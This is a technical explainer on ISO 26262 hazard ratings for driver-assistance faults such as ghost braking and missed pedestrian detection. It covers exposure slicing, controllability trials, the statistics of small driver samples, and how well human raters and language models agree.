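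Ghost braking on a bus can injure passengers without a collision. The Federal Transit Administration study cites experiments in which forward-facing passengers without a handhold lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g, or 1.3 metres per second squared. That is less than the 1.5 metres per second squared that hardly disturbs the car behind. How fast the braking builds up also matters, because people need about a second to shift their bodies and regain their balance. The study therefore recommends limiting the build-up to 0.3 g per second.

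A passenger who falls in the aisle may suffer only bruises, which is S1. An older passenger may break a hip, which is an AIS 3 injury, and the class would be S2 if more than one fall in ten caused such an injury. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), an edition of the J2980 guideline, offers little help with this because it covers only hazards that involve a collision.

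### Two ways to measure exposure

Analysts can measure exposure as a share of operating time or as a frequency. The annex to ISO 26262 gives typical values for both.

| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | not specified | less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | below 1% | a few times a year |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | once a month or more |
| E4 | above 10% | on almost every drive |

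The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends choosing between duration and frequency based on when the failure has an effect. Duration suits a fault with an immediate effect, such as headlights that go out at night. Frequency suits a fault that shows only in certain situations. A failed airbag, for example, does no harm until the car crashes, so exposure depends on how often crashes happen.

A missed detection resembles the dead airbag. The detector may always have been weak at recognising people in dark coats, but the weakness does no harm until such a person stands in the car's path, so frequency is the right measure of exposure. Suppose a driver spends five hours a week at the wheel and twice a week has a pedestrian in the car's path for three seconds. By frequency this is E3. By duration it is 6 seconds in 18,000, or 0.03%, which is E2. With S3 and C1, the frequency rating gives ASIL A, while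 the duration rating gives QM, which would remove the hazard from the ISO 26262 process altogether.

Ghost braking resembles the headlight case. If the fault can occur at any moment, the danger depends on whether a vehicle is close behind at that moment, so the relevant measure is the share of driving time spent with a vehicle close behind. For most drivers this will be well above 10%, which is E4. Rating by frequency gives the same result, since a vehicle follows closely at some point on almost every drive.

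Analysts rarely have to estimate these shares from scratch. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes how the German carmakers' association VDA collected driving statistics and used them to compile a catalogue of typical situations, each with an exposure class.

Such statistics describe average human driving. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, warns that automated vehicles may behave differently and so may meet dangerous situations more or less often. The warning applies less strongly to driver assistance, because a car using adaptive cruise control is probably on a larger and busier road than the average car.

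Averages also hide differences between vehicles. Steep hills may be rare for most cars, but a bus with one on its route climbs it many times a day. The Federal Transit Administration study notes this but uses national averages because it does not concern a particular route. A carmaker has the same problem with a driver who passes the same confusing road sign on the way to work every morning.

### Slicing a situation until the rating falls

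The exposure class depends on how finely analysts divide driving situations. Suppose another vehicle follows closely behind for 30% of driving time. Ghost braking in this situation is E4 and, with S3 and C3, gets ASIL D. If an analyst divides the situation by speed, road type, weather and time of day into 40 smaller ones, each covering 0.75% of driving time, each is E2 and gets ASIL B. The safety goal takes the highest of these grades, so it also gets ASIL B.

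The danger in this example has not changed. The 40 situations still add up to 30% of driving time, but the method does not use that total because it rates one event at a time.

Some division is necessary. A pedestrian in a car park and one on a country road need different ratings because the impact speeds differ. A sensible rule is to separate two situations only if the difference between them changes severity or controllability, and otherwise to merge them before rating exposure. In the example, "at dusk" should be a separate situation if following drivers react later at dusk, but not merely because dusk is short.

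The ISO 26262 rule against overly narrow situations sets no numerical limit on how finely situations can be divided. In practice, the level of detail depends largely on reviewers and on catalogues such as the VDA's, which fix it before anyone knows the result. The concept-phase part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), has a separate clause on verifying the analysis.

It is hard for outsiders to see how well such a review works. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,000 anonymised ratings from industrial projects, all for unintended drive force. Two safety engineers reviewed each rating and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. This suggests that trained reviewers are consistent, but it is weaker evidence about slicing, because both reviewers received the same ready-made description of the situation.

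Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The best score was 0.51 for severity and 0.32 for exposure, where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. Exposure scores may be lower because a description of the situation includes the speeds and the people involved, which largely determine severity, but not how often anyone drives in that situation.

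### Why exposure is not the failure rate

Exposure for ghost braking depends on how often a vehicle is close behind, not on how often the function fails. A test fleet's record of one ghost-braking event in 100,000 km therefore would not justify a rating of E1 ("very low probability"). Lowering the ASIL because failures are expected to be rare assumes the success of work that the lower ASIL would no longer require.

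Exposure is easy to separate from the likelihood of failure when the fault is a broken transistor, because the transistor fails whether or not another vehicle is following. The two are harder to separate for learned perception, because its errors depend on what the sensors see. For example, a detector may mistake the shadow of a motorway bridge for an obstacle. The shadow seems to belong under exposure because it is part of the driving situation, like the traffic and the weather, but it also causes the failure.

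If a car passes ten such bridges an hour and spends a second in front of each, it faces a shadow for 0.3% of the time. An analyst who defines the situation as "bridge shadow ahead, vehicle close behind" will rate exposure E2, and with S2 and C3 the event gets ASIL A. If the definition leaves out the shadow, exposure is E4 and the event gets ASIL C. The lower grade is wrong if the company also cites the fleet's low failure rate, because that rate is low partly because shadows are rare, and their rarity would be counted twice.

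ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, requires analysts to distinguish the occurrence of a triggering condition from exposure to a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard for adding "occurrence" as a fourth factor of risk, beside severity, exposure and controllability, without defining it. The standard also keeps the ISO 26262 definition of exposure, which refers to an operational situation, but its diagrams link exposure to a "scenario".

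This confusion appears when Expósito Jiménez and colleagues assign an exposure class to each triggering condition for their driverless robot. They rate heavy fog that causes false braking as S1 and E2, and heavy snow that hides an obstacle as S2 and E1. The exposure classes describe how often fog or snow occurs. The paper does not calculate an ASIL, but it assumes C3 for every hazard, so both events would add up to 6 and be QM. In its use case, however, the robot always drives toward a stationary object. If exposure meant the presence of something to hit, the snow event would be E4, and the sum of 9 would give ASIL C.

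Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose sorting the conditions by two questions: does the condition affect what the sensors receive, and does it affect whether the faulty behaviour leads to harm? The colour of an obstacle affects only the camera image, road friction affects only the harm, and an obstacle in the lane affects both.

In the bridge example, the shadow affects only the image, so it belongs with the causes of failure. The vehicle behind affects only the harm, so it belongs under exposure. Most conditions can be classified this way, but some affect both the function and the harm. Low sun ahead can interfere with the camera and also dazzles the driver behind, who is looking in the same direction. Heavy rain can disturb the sensors and lengthens the following car's stopping distance. Failure is then both more likely and more dangerous, so multiplying separate averages for failure and exposure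 would understate the risk. Analysts can avoid this by rating low sun as a separate situation and measuring the failure rate in that situation.

### One hazard on two roads

If a car's emergency brake falsely commands full braking for two seconds at 100 km/h, the car slows to about 35 km/h. On an empty rural road, the belted occupants are startled, but their chance of injury is well below 10%. In dense motorway traffic, a car of equal mass follows closely. If its driver does not brake, it hits the front car at a closing speed of 65 km/h, and each car has a delta-V of about 32 km/h. The motorway case uses the controllability class assumed earlier for SMIRK.

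| | Empty rural road | Dense motorway traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: fright, no injury expected | S2: delta-V of 32 km/h |
| Exposure | E4: common | E4: more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | irrelevant after S0 | C3 |
| Grade | QM | ASIL C |

Assessing the two roads separately is legitimate because the absence of other traffic changes the severity. However, this doesn't lower the requirements for the function, because the same software runs on both roads and the safety goal "prevent unintended emergency braking" inherits ASIL C from the motorway.

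The motorway rating can move by one grade in either direction. An analyst who treats the whole closing speed as delta-V would choose S3, which raises the rating to ASIL D. If the typical buyer spends only 5% of driving time in dense motorway traffic, exposure drops to E3 and the rating to ASIL B. J2980 gives a typical range of ASIL B to C for excessive braking in cars, according to the comparison in the Federal Transit Administration study. The bus functions in that study ranged from QM to ASIL C, with the lowest grades for functions that operate only at low speed in depots and car parks.

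## Controllability and how it is assessed

The C3 rating for ghost braking in dense motorway traffic, which led to ASIL C, was an assumption. To justify C3 or a lower controllability class, a carmaker needs evidence about how people react when a car does something it should not.

### Whose reaction counts

*Objektive Bewertung der Kontrollierbarkeit nicht situationsgerechter Reaktionen umfeldsensorbasierter Fahrerassistenzsysteme* (Weitzel, 2013), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, examines how to test drivers' control over false reactions of driver-assistance systems. The thesis quotes a 2009 draft of ISO 26262, in which the controllability class depends on the share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid a specified harm.

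| Class | Share usually able to avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | controllable in general, with no figure |
| C1 | 99% or more |
| C2 | 90% or more |
| C3 | less than 90% |

The classes differ greatly in width. Ten times as many people fail to control an event at the lower limit of C2 as at the lower limit of C1. C3 includes both events that 89% of drivers can control and events that nobody can.

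The person who has to react is usually the driver, but it can be someone else, and Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of a car's way. In ghost braking, the driver of the braking car may be able to override the function, but avoiding a collision depends mostly on the driver behind. Weitzel points out that the driver of the braking car has to notice that the car has judged the situation differently, while the driver behind has to respond to another vehicle's unforeseeable behaviour. A carmaker can prepare the driver of its own car with a handbook or a dashboard warning, but it can't reach the driver behind in these ways.

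The definition concerns average drivers, according to Kugler Maag, so each carmaker has to decide what an average driver is, which may depend on the region where the car will be sold. ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is licensed, fit to drive and obeying the traffic rules. To recruit participants for his trials, Weitzel followed earlier research that reduces the differences between drivers to age and driving experience. He treated the two as correlated and aimed for equal numbers of men and women.

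The controllability thresholds depend on the slowest drivers, so the word "average" is misleading here. An event is C1 only if at least 99% of drivers can cope with it, so testing only alert 30-year-olds is weak evidence that an event meets this threshold.

The assumption that drivers obey the rules is also a problem when assessing ghost braking. The drivers least able to stop are those who follow too closely, often illegally. An analyst who leaves them out will rate the event as easier to control, although they are common on real roads and the people in the front car may be the ones hurt. The thresholds refer to all drivers or other traffic participants, which is a good reason to include drivers who follow too closely.

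### Severity, the duty to supervise, and comfort

Severity describes the harm that occurs if nobody averts it, while controllability describes whether somebody can avert it. A late reaction affects both. Suppose a driver brakes late and hits a pedestrian at 25 km/h instead of 50 km/h. An analyst can either rate the outcome as S2 or credit the driver with avoiding the fatal harm originally specified, but lowering both ratings would count the same braking twice. Trials usually avoid this problem by treating any collision as a failure.

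A legal duty to control the car is different from the ability to do so. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Weitzel discusses, requires every driver to be in control of the vehicle at all times, and drivers who use Level 2 assistance have a similar duty to supervise it. The duty helps settle who is responsible after a crash. But if only 80% of drivers brake in time when the function misses a pedestrian, the event is C3, even if all of them had a duty to watch the road.

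Comfort is a poor guide to controllability because people can feel in control without knowing how close they came to a crash. When Weitzel asked participants in his trials whether they had been in control throughout, most said they had been fully or mostly in control, and fewer than 10% said they mostly had not. Many also reported braking lightly, but in one series every measured deceleration was above 5 m/s², which is hard braking. Weitzel suggests that the participants misjudged their own braking or that the car's brake assist amplified it. Conversely, a sharp jolt at walking pace may annoy everyone in the car and still be C0.

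### Four ways of assessing it

Expert judgement comes first because ISO 26262 requires a rating while the function is still only an abstract description. Experts can draw on similar systems, earlier tests and checklists. *User studies for the evaluation of human-machine-interaction with partial automated driving functions*, a report from the German road research institute BASt, presents two standardised methods for functions that steer and control speed under supervision. One is an expert evaluation, with criteria that include whether drivers understand the system, know what it is doing and react safely at its limits. Experts can probably tell whether an event is easy or impossible to control, but they have much less basis for judging whether 97% or 99.5% of drivers could control it, which decides between C2 and C1.

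A driving simulator can present the same dangerous event to every participant without risk. Weitzel cites a simulator study of drivers who follow a car whose emergency brake activates. He also cites doubts about whether reactions in a simulator carry over to the road, particularly when the driver must judge how fast a gap is closing. A screen gives weaker cues to distance than a real car ahead, and participants know that a crash will not hurt them. In a hybrid method, the participant drives a real car on an empty track while a headset shows simulated traffic.

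On a test track, participants drive a real car and feel real braking. The event has to surprise them, so the researchers conceal the purpose of the trial. The researchers also need equipment that makes a collision seem likely but prevents injury.

Weitzel proposes using field data from large studies in which instrumented cars record ordinary drivers on everyday trips. If drivers often meet situations in traffic that look the same to them as a false activation, and these end harmlessly, this supports a good controllability rating. Field data can also contain enough events to test a 99% controllability claim, which is almost impossible on a track. However, a carmaker has no field data on a new function until people are driving with it. Recordings also mix many influences, and a hundred events from one driver are less informative than one event from each of a hundred drivers.

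Some researchers combine these methods. Weitzel describes work by Ebel and colleagues, who fed data from long test drives into a model of driver reactions. They simulated how often and how severely a following car would hit one that braked suddenly. The result depends on the reaction model, which has to come from tests with people.

### The European code of practice

Carmakers once had no common targets for how a driver and an assistance function should work together. Three European research projects called RESPONSE, which ran from 1998 to 2008, produced a voluntary code of practice for developing driver assistance. EUCAR (2022), the research association of European carmakers, describes this work in a successor code for automated driving.

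According to Weitzel, the code recommends procedures for each phase of development. It contains questionnaires on how drivers and the function interact, in 18 categories such as predictability, trust and comprehensibility. It also compares the advantages and drawbacks of expert assessments, simulator studies and trials with drivers.

Under the code's best-known rule, a company needs at least 20 valid trials to confirm C2, and the driver must control the situation in every one. Each trial is scored as either controlled or not controlled. According to the code, C2 is the only class that such trials can confirm with reasonable effort. Weitzel reports that, in practice, experts decide whether an event that passes should be rated C1 instead.

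The successor code keeps controllability as a separate topic and pairs it with customer clinics, in which companies test a function with potential buyers. The same chapter covers trust, misuse, driver monitoring and driver training.

### What twenty successful drivers prove

Suppose a share p of all drivers can control an event. If researchers pick n drivers at random and surprise each of them with the event once, each driver has a probability p of succeeding, and the probability that all n succeed is pⁿ.

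If p is low, a trial without failures is unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. A trial in which everyone succeeds therefore supports a share of at least p, at 95% confidence, once

pⁿ < 0.05, or n > ln 0.05 / ln p.

If all 20 drivers in a trial control the event, the lower 95% confidence limit on the share of drivers who can control it is the twentieth root of 0.05, or 86%, which the code states as 85%. If the true share were 85%, all 20 would succeed in 3.9% of trials. At 90%, all 20 would succeed in 12% of trials, so 20 successes don't rule out a true share slightly below 90%. Supporting 90% takes 29 drivers, all successful, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, and supporting 99% takes 299.

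The 95% figure means that a function that too few drivers can control would pass the trial less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that enough drivers can control the particular function being tested.

A trial can also allow for failures, but then it needs more drivers. Weitzel calculated how many.

| Drivers who fail | Drivers needed for 90% (C2) | Drivers needed for 99% (C1) |
|---|---|---|
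| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 |

Researchers have to choose a row before they start testing. If they plan for 29 drivers, see one fail and then continue to 46, they give the function another opportunity to pass, and the risk of passing it wrongly rises above 5%.

Small trials also fail many functions that should pass. If 95% of drivers can control an event, it is C2, but a trial with 29 drivers has only a 23% chance of ending without a failure. That chance rises to 41% if 97% of drivers can control the event, and to 75% if 99% can. With 103 drivers and up to five failures allowed, an event that 97% can control passes 91% of the time. A failed trial is therefore weak evidence for C3. Weitzel starts every event at C3 and lowers the class only when the evidence supports it, so an event that fails its trial stays at C3.

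### Claims of C2 and C1

Strictly speaking, 20 successes out of 20 do not support C2. Weitzel calls the code's 85% a concession to the effort of testing. The concession is easier to accept if other evidence supports C2, for example if all 20 drivers stopped with plenty of room. The result is much less reassuring if several of them stopped with only a metre to spare.

A C1 rating is hard to support with a trial. Even if 99.9% of drivers could control an event, a trial with 299 drivers would have a 26% chance of at least one failure. Hardly anyone will run such a trial for a single hazardous event, so a C1 rating nearly always rests on judgement or on experience from the road. The C1 that Werling and colleagues gave to a car drifting gently out of its lane and the C1 in the illustrative rating of SMIRK's missed pedestrian may well be right, but neither is based on a trial with drivers.

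The numbers also apply to only one situation and one way of braking. Five situations, two speeds and three braking profiles make 30 combinations, and testing each with 29 drivers takes 870 people who have not been surprised before. After a change to the function, the company has to repeat the trials unless it can show that the old results still apply. A study for BASt, *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung* (Weitzel, Winner and colleagues, 2014), found the effort so great that developers have to concentrate on the most important situations and obtain results that carry over to other systems.

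Developers can change the function instead of gathering more evidence. A shorter or gentler intervention gives drivers more time. Weitzel describes one limit on strength and duration that keeps interventions controllable for 90% of drivers, and a tighter one that keeps them controllable for 99%. The tighter limit also reduces the number of real collisions the function can prevent.

### A trailer that brakes without warning

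Weitzel's trials show how much work it takes to produce a small amount of evidence. At an airfield belonging to the university in Darmstadt, he studied drivers following a car that brakes for no reason. Participants drove behind a device called EVITA, which consists of a towing vehicle connected by a winch cable to a trailer with the realistic rear end of a car.

The participants did not know the purpose of the trial. They followed the trailer at 60 to 65 km/h, and a light on its rear showed whether their distance was right. The planned headway was 1.8 seconds, or 30 metres at 60 km/h. Once the distance was steady, the driver of the towing vehicle triggered the trailer's brakes, and the cable unwound as the trailer fell back toward the participant. A radar in the trailer monitored the closing gap. Before a collision could happen, the winch locked and the cable pulled the trailer away. The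 shortest time to collision (TTC) the device could produce was about 0.8 seconds.

Since no one could crash, Weitzel had to work out who would have. The key quantity is the point of no return, the distance at which even full braking no longer prevents a collision. While the vehicle ahead is still moving, it is

distance = (closing speed)² / (2 × difference in deceleration).

If the vehicle ahead slows at 5 metres per second squared and the follower can brake at up to 9, the difference is 4. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the point of no return is then a gap of 8 metres. Weitzel took the speeds, the gap and the participant's braking at the moment the device ended the trial, and calculated the smallest gap that would have followed if the braking had stayed constant. He counted a gap below zero as a failure.

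He ran four series of trials. In three, the participants had no other task, and the trailer braked partially, fully or in stages that began gently. In the fourth, it braked partially while the participant was reading a navigation text placed in the passenger's footwell. The trials came from three studies with 96 valid runs, but only 52 had consistent distance measurements, with 12 to 14 in each series.

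Counting successes in so few runs can't support C2. Even if all 14 drivers in a series succeed, the count supports a success rate of only 81%. Weitzel therefore also used the size of the gaps. He fitted a bell curve to the smallest gaps in each series, assumed the least favourable average and spread compatible with the data, and calculated what share of the curve lay below zero. The last column shows the controllability class for each of his upper limits.

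| Braking of the trailer | Participant | Estimate from simulation | Upper limit from the trial | Class supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | no other task | 10% fail | 3% fail | C2 |
| Full | no other task | 10% fail | 23% fail | C3 |
| In stages | no other task | 1% fail | 1% fail | C1, just |
| Partial | reading a text | 50% fail | 18% fail | C3 |

The 23% for full braking is an upper limit on the share of drivers who would crash, not an estimate of that share. It is based on data from 12 drivers, and Weitzel expects a larger sample to give a more precise figure. The result for braking in stages needs the most caution. Its upper limit of 1% holds only if the bell curve also describes very late reactions, and a sample of 14 people is unlikely to include any.

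The difference between the two series with partial braking is more robust. The participants who were reading reacted much later than the others, and the upper limit rose from 3% to 18%. To obtain one figure for traffic as a whole, Weitzel weighted the two conditions by how common they are, assuming that drivers take long glances away from the road 20% of the time:

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 18% = 6%.

This corresponds to C2. The same calculation with the estimates from his simulation gives 18%, or C3, so the trials lowered the rating by one class. The share of long glances is also an assumption. If it were 50%, the result would be 10.5%, and the event would be rated C3 again.

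### Why test drivers may cope better than ordinary drivers

The calculations depend on participants reacting as they would on the road. Small differences in alertness have a large effect. In Weitzel's simulation of partial braking, an attentive driver had 1.34 seconds to react, and at most 10% of drivers failed. A long glance away reduced the available time by 0.75 seconds, to 0.59 seconds, and the estimated failure rate rose to as much as 50%. A trial that makes people react a few tenths of a second faster than usual can therefore move an event into a better controllability class.

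People in an unfamiliar car on an airfield, with a researcher in the back seat, are likely to be more alert than someone driving home from work. Reaction times in the trials were shorter than in Weitzel's simulation. He suggests that the unusual surroundings made the participants more attentive and that earlier experience gave some of them an advantage.

Some participants had already seen the trailer brake in other experiments on the same day or site. To make them less suspicious, the researchers drove with them for a while without any braking and told them that a final comparison drive would involve no dangerous situation. This deception may reduce their expectation of braking but probably doesn't remove it, because a driver who has seen the trailer brake unexpectedly will watch it more closely.

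Researchers can't replace 60 drivers with 20 who each do three runs, because the later runs are too easy and one person's results resemble each other. A driver with slow reactions, for example, may fail all three times. The formula pⁿ treats every run as independent, so it would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Safety precautions also exclude the most dangerous situations. Weitzel identified a headway of 0.7 seconds as particularly important, but in preliminary tests he could not persuade unsuspecting participants in an unfamiliar car to follow that closely. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, the time a follower has to react is about the headway minus the time the brakes need to build up force. Weitzel calculated that a driver has 1.42 seconds to react to full braking at a headway of 1.8 seconds, and 0.36 seconds at a headway of 0.7 seconds. Using a simulation, he estimated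 that at least 90% of drivers would fail at the shorter headway. The trials therefore support a controllability rating only for drivers who keep their distance, in daylight and without rain.

Losing data can bias the result in the same direction. The sensors had the most difficulty when the closing speed was high and the gap was small, and Weitzel had to exclude runs with contradictory distance measurements. Those conditions are typical of near misses, so near misses may have been more common among the excluded runs than among the rest.

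Other features of the design make the results look worse than they should. For attentive drivers, the device ended the run before the point of no return, and the calculation assumed that they would not have braked any harder, although some would have. Measurement errors also widened the spread of the gaps, which raised the upper limits. It is hard to tell which of these effects is larger, but for ghost braking the lack of tailgaters is probably the most serious weakness in the evidence.

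### How far raters agree

Most controllability ratings come from experts rather than trials, so it matters whether another team would reach the same result. Kugler Maag writes that a HARA ultimately depends on the people who carry it out, even though the method is prescribed. Catalogues of typical ratings are not binding, because the carmaker remains responsible for assessing its own vehicle.

The most extensive figure is the roughly 90% agreement between the two reviewers of SAFARI, a collection of industrial ratings that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026. This figure covers everything they reviewed, including hazard descriptions and safety goals, so agreement on controllability alone could be lower. The reviewers had also practised on borderline controllability cases beforehand. They were checking analyses from earlier workshops, and agreeing with an existing rating is easier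 than reaching the same one independently.

Agreement by chance makes the figure harder to interpret. If there were only two classes and each reviewer chose the more common one 80% of the time without looking at the case, they would still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible. In this example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, which is good but far from perfect. The ratings in SAFARI are also concentrated in a few common classes, so some of the agreement there must be due to chance.

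Published analyses of the same hazards differ more widely. In their 2024 test of AI-assisted hazard analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues gave a missed obstacle ASIL D and false braking ASIL C. ASIL D requires C3, so they treated the missed obstacle as difficult or impossible for the driver to control. In the illustrative grades for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated false braking higher than a missed pedestrian because they considered the missed pedestrian easy for the driver to control.

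The brake in the 2024 analysis operates at up to 150 km/h, and the hazardous event occurs at highway speed, while SMIRK's road has a 70 km/h limit. A driver has less time at higher speeds, which could justify a worse controllability class. But the gap between a highly controllable event and a C3 event is large, and different assumptions about whether the driver is watching the road probably explain part of it.

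Abbaspour and colleagues gave two groups of four engineers the same emergency brake to analyse. One group used generative AI and finished in 20 hours, and the other worked by hand and took 100. The paper compares the time taken and the number of hazards found, but not the classes the groups assigned. Comparing those classes would have directly tested whether the groups agreed. A useful study would give several teams the same events and record their controllability ratings before they discuss them. It could then have drivers face some of those events on a track, since teams can agree and still be wrong.

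### Language models and a road user 33 metres ahead

The nine language models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on controllability than on severity and exposure. The best macro-F1 score, out of 1, was 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the resulting ASIL. Wu and colleagues also reviewed the errors manually and identified controllability as a main source of wrong grades.

A simple set of rules came close to these results. It assigns C2 if nobody is driving or if the other road user is closer than a safe distance, and C0 otherwise. It scored 0.145 for controllability and beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, although it checks only two conditions and the models had the full description of the situation.

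Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made the controllability ratings worse. The score of GPT-5.5, the best model on this task, fell from 0.216 to 0.058. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly graded as QM rose from 15% to 41%. These errors are more dangerous than grading a case too high, because they understate the risk.

In one of the published errors, a model overestimated how hard an event would be to control. A car slowing down at 40 km/h as it approaches an urban crossing produces unrequested drive torque while a vulnerable road user is crossing its lane 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the event E4, S3 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model assigned the same exposure and severity but rated controllability C3, which raises the grade to ASIL D. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's rating reflected how badly the person could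 be hurt and neglected the distance available for braking.

The distance supports the engineers' C1 rating. At a constant 40 km/h, the car takes three seconds to cover 33 metres, and full braking stops it in about 7 metres. The driver therefore has more than two seconds to start braking, although the unwanted torque shortens this time and works against the brakes. Since the car is already slowing, the driver's foot may be on the brake pedal. Most people could probably stop in time, but C1 requires 99% of them to do so. The engineers' rating is a judgement, and confirming it on a track would require testing 299 drivers without a failure.

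## Whether drivers make up for a missed detection

Borg and colleagues judged SMIRK's failure to detect a pedestrian to be highly controllable because the driver can still brake. The illustrative C1 rating holds only if at least 99% of drivers avoid the harm without a warning, because the function can't warn of a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

### Four steps to a timely reaction

To make up for a missed detection, the driver has to be looking at the road, notice the threat, realise that the car is not going to act, and then brake or steer in time. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if 99% of drivers manage each step after managing the ones before it, only 96% manage all four, which is C2. To reach C1, the average step has to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

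Paying attention is hard when there is little to do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reviews research on people who supervise a car. They tend to pick up their phones, and even without a phone their minds wander when the drive is monotonous. An unexpected failure may then leave them too little time to work out what is happening around them.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured how much later drivers respond to a hazard when supervising assistance than when driving manually. In a simulator, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off Level 2 assistance. The researchers timed the first clear press of the brake or turn of the wheel from the moment the hazard developed.

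| Hazard | TTC at that moment | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 2 s | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 4 s | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 2.5 s | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

Drivers first looked at these hazards at about the same time in both conditions, so the delay of roughly 0.6 to 1 second arose between seeing the hazard and acting on it.

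### A pedestrian 27 metres ahead

The car was travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and was 2 seconds, or 27 metres, away when the pedestrian from the left stepped out. Full braking at 9 metres per second squared takes 10 metres, which leaves 17 metres, or about 1.25 seconds, before full braking has to start.

The average manual driver saw the pedestrian approaching and acted before she was in the road. With Level 2 assistance, the average driver acted after 0.39 seconds and had almost 0.9 seconds to spare. If a driver waits one second longer to see whether the car will brake, full braking starts after 1.39 seconds and the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. A driver who does nothing hits her at 48 km/h, well above the 37 km/h at which S3 begins.

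The controllability class depends on the slowest drivers, so averages can't determine it. A first light touch of the brake is also not full braking. Participants could easily be ready in the simulator, because a potential hazard appeared about once a minute and Lee and colleagues had told them that the assistance could not detect any of these hazards. But participants had also been asked to keep the assistance on as much as possible, and braking switched it off. This may have discouraged early, precautionary braking and exaggerated the delay.

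### When emergency braking misses

AEB matters mainly when the driver has already failed to look, notice or react. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, the brakes had to reach full force by a TTC of 0.77 seconds. If AEB does nothing, a driver who starts to react only at that point will probably hit the pedestrian before braking.

The controllability class therefore depends on which encounters the analyst counts. Most drivers see most pedestrians and slow down long before AEB would act, so the share of drivers who avoid a collision may be very high across all encounters. Among drivers who have still not reacted when AEB should act, that share is close to zero. The analyst can use either set of encounters, as long as the exposure and controllability ratings are based on the same one.

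| Encounters counted | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians crossing ahead | S3 | E3 | C1 | ASIL A |
| Only those to whom the driver has not reacted | S3 | E1 | C3 | ASIL A |
| Exposure from the small group, controllability from the large one | S3 | E1 | C1 | QM |

Coming this close to a pedestrian without reacting is rated E1 on the assumption that it happens to most drivers less than once a year. If it happens a few times a year, exposure is E2 and the grade rises to ASIL B. The QM rating is a mistake because it counts drivers' usual reaction twice, first to rate the event as rare and then to rate it as controllable.

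Ordinary driving provides some evidence for the C1 rating. If a missed detection leaves the car as it would be without AEB, accident records and recordings from cars without AEB show how often drivers cope alone. This evidence is not valid if drivers pay less attention because they have AEB.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

When drivers using Level 2 assistance see a stopped car ahead, they may have already watched the system slow down for dozens of others, so they have good reason to expect it to do so again.

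Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to test what happens when the system misses a detection. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021) later analysed in detail how the 76 drivers in two of these experiments reacted.

The participants supervised a Volvo that followed another car around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat controlled the Volvo to imitate highly reliable automation. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they had to step in whenever necessary. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder.

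After 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres (3 seconds) away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Full braking from 70 km/h takes 21 metres, so participants had about two seconds to start braking. They could also briefly see the object from about 200 metres away, before the car ahead hid it again.

| Group | Crashed |
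|---|---|
| All drivers | 21 of 76 (28%) |
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Could take their hands off | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Faced the inflatable car | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Faced the garbage bag | 13 of 46 (28%) |
| Reported high trust in the system | 21 of 46 (46%) |
| Reported low or medium trust | 0 of 30 |

The drivers who crashed were looking at the object. None of them braked, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, and almost half never began to steer. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the object, most steered around it and only six braked. Steering was enough on an empty track, but a driver with a car in the next lane may have to brake.

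C3 is the only class that fits this event. If 90% of drivers could control it, about 8 of the 76 participants would have crashed, but 21 did, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Those who faced the inflatable car crashed just as often as those who faced the garbage bag, which some may have thought harmless.

The link with trust is less certain than the crash rate, because participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an object may explain it by saying they trusted the car. The crash rate on the road could be lower or higher than in the study. A production car would often have a separate collision warning or AEB, which could prevent some of these crashes, but its owner may have built up trust over months of smooth driving rather than half an hour.

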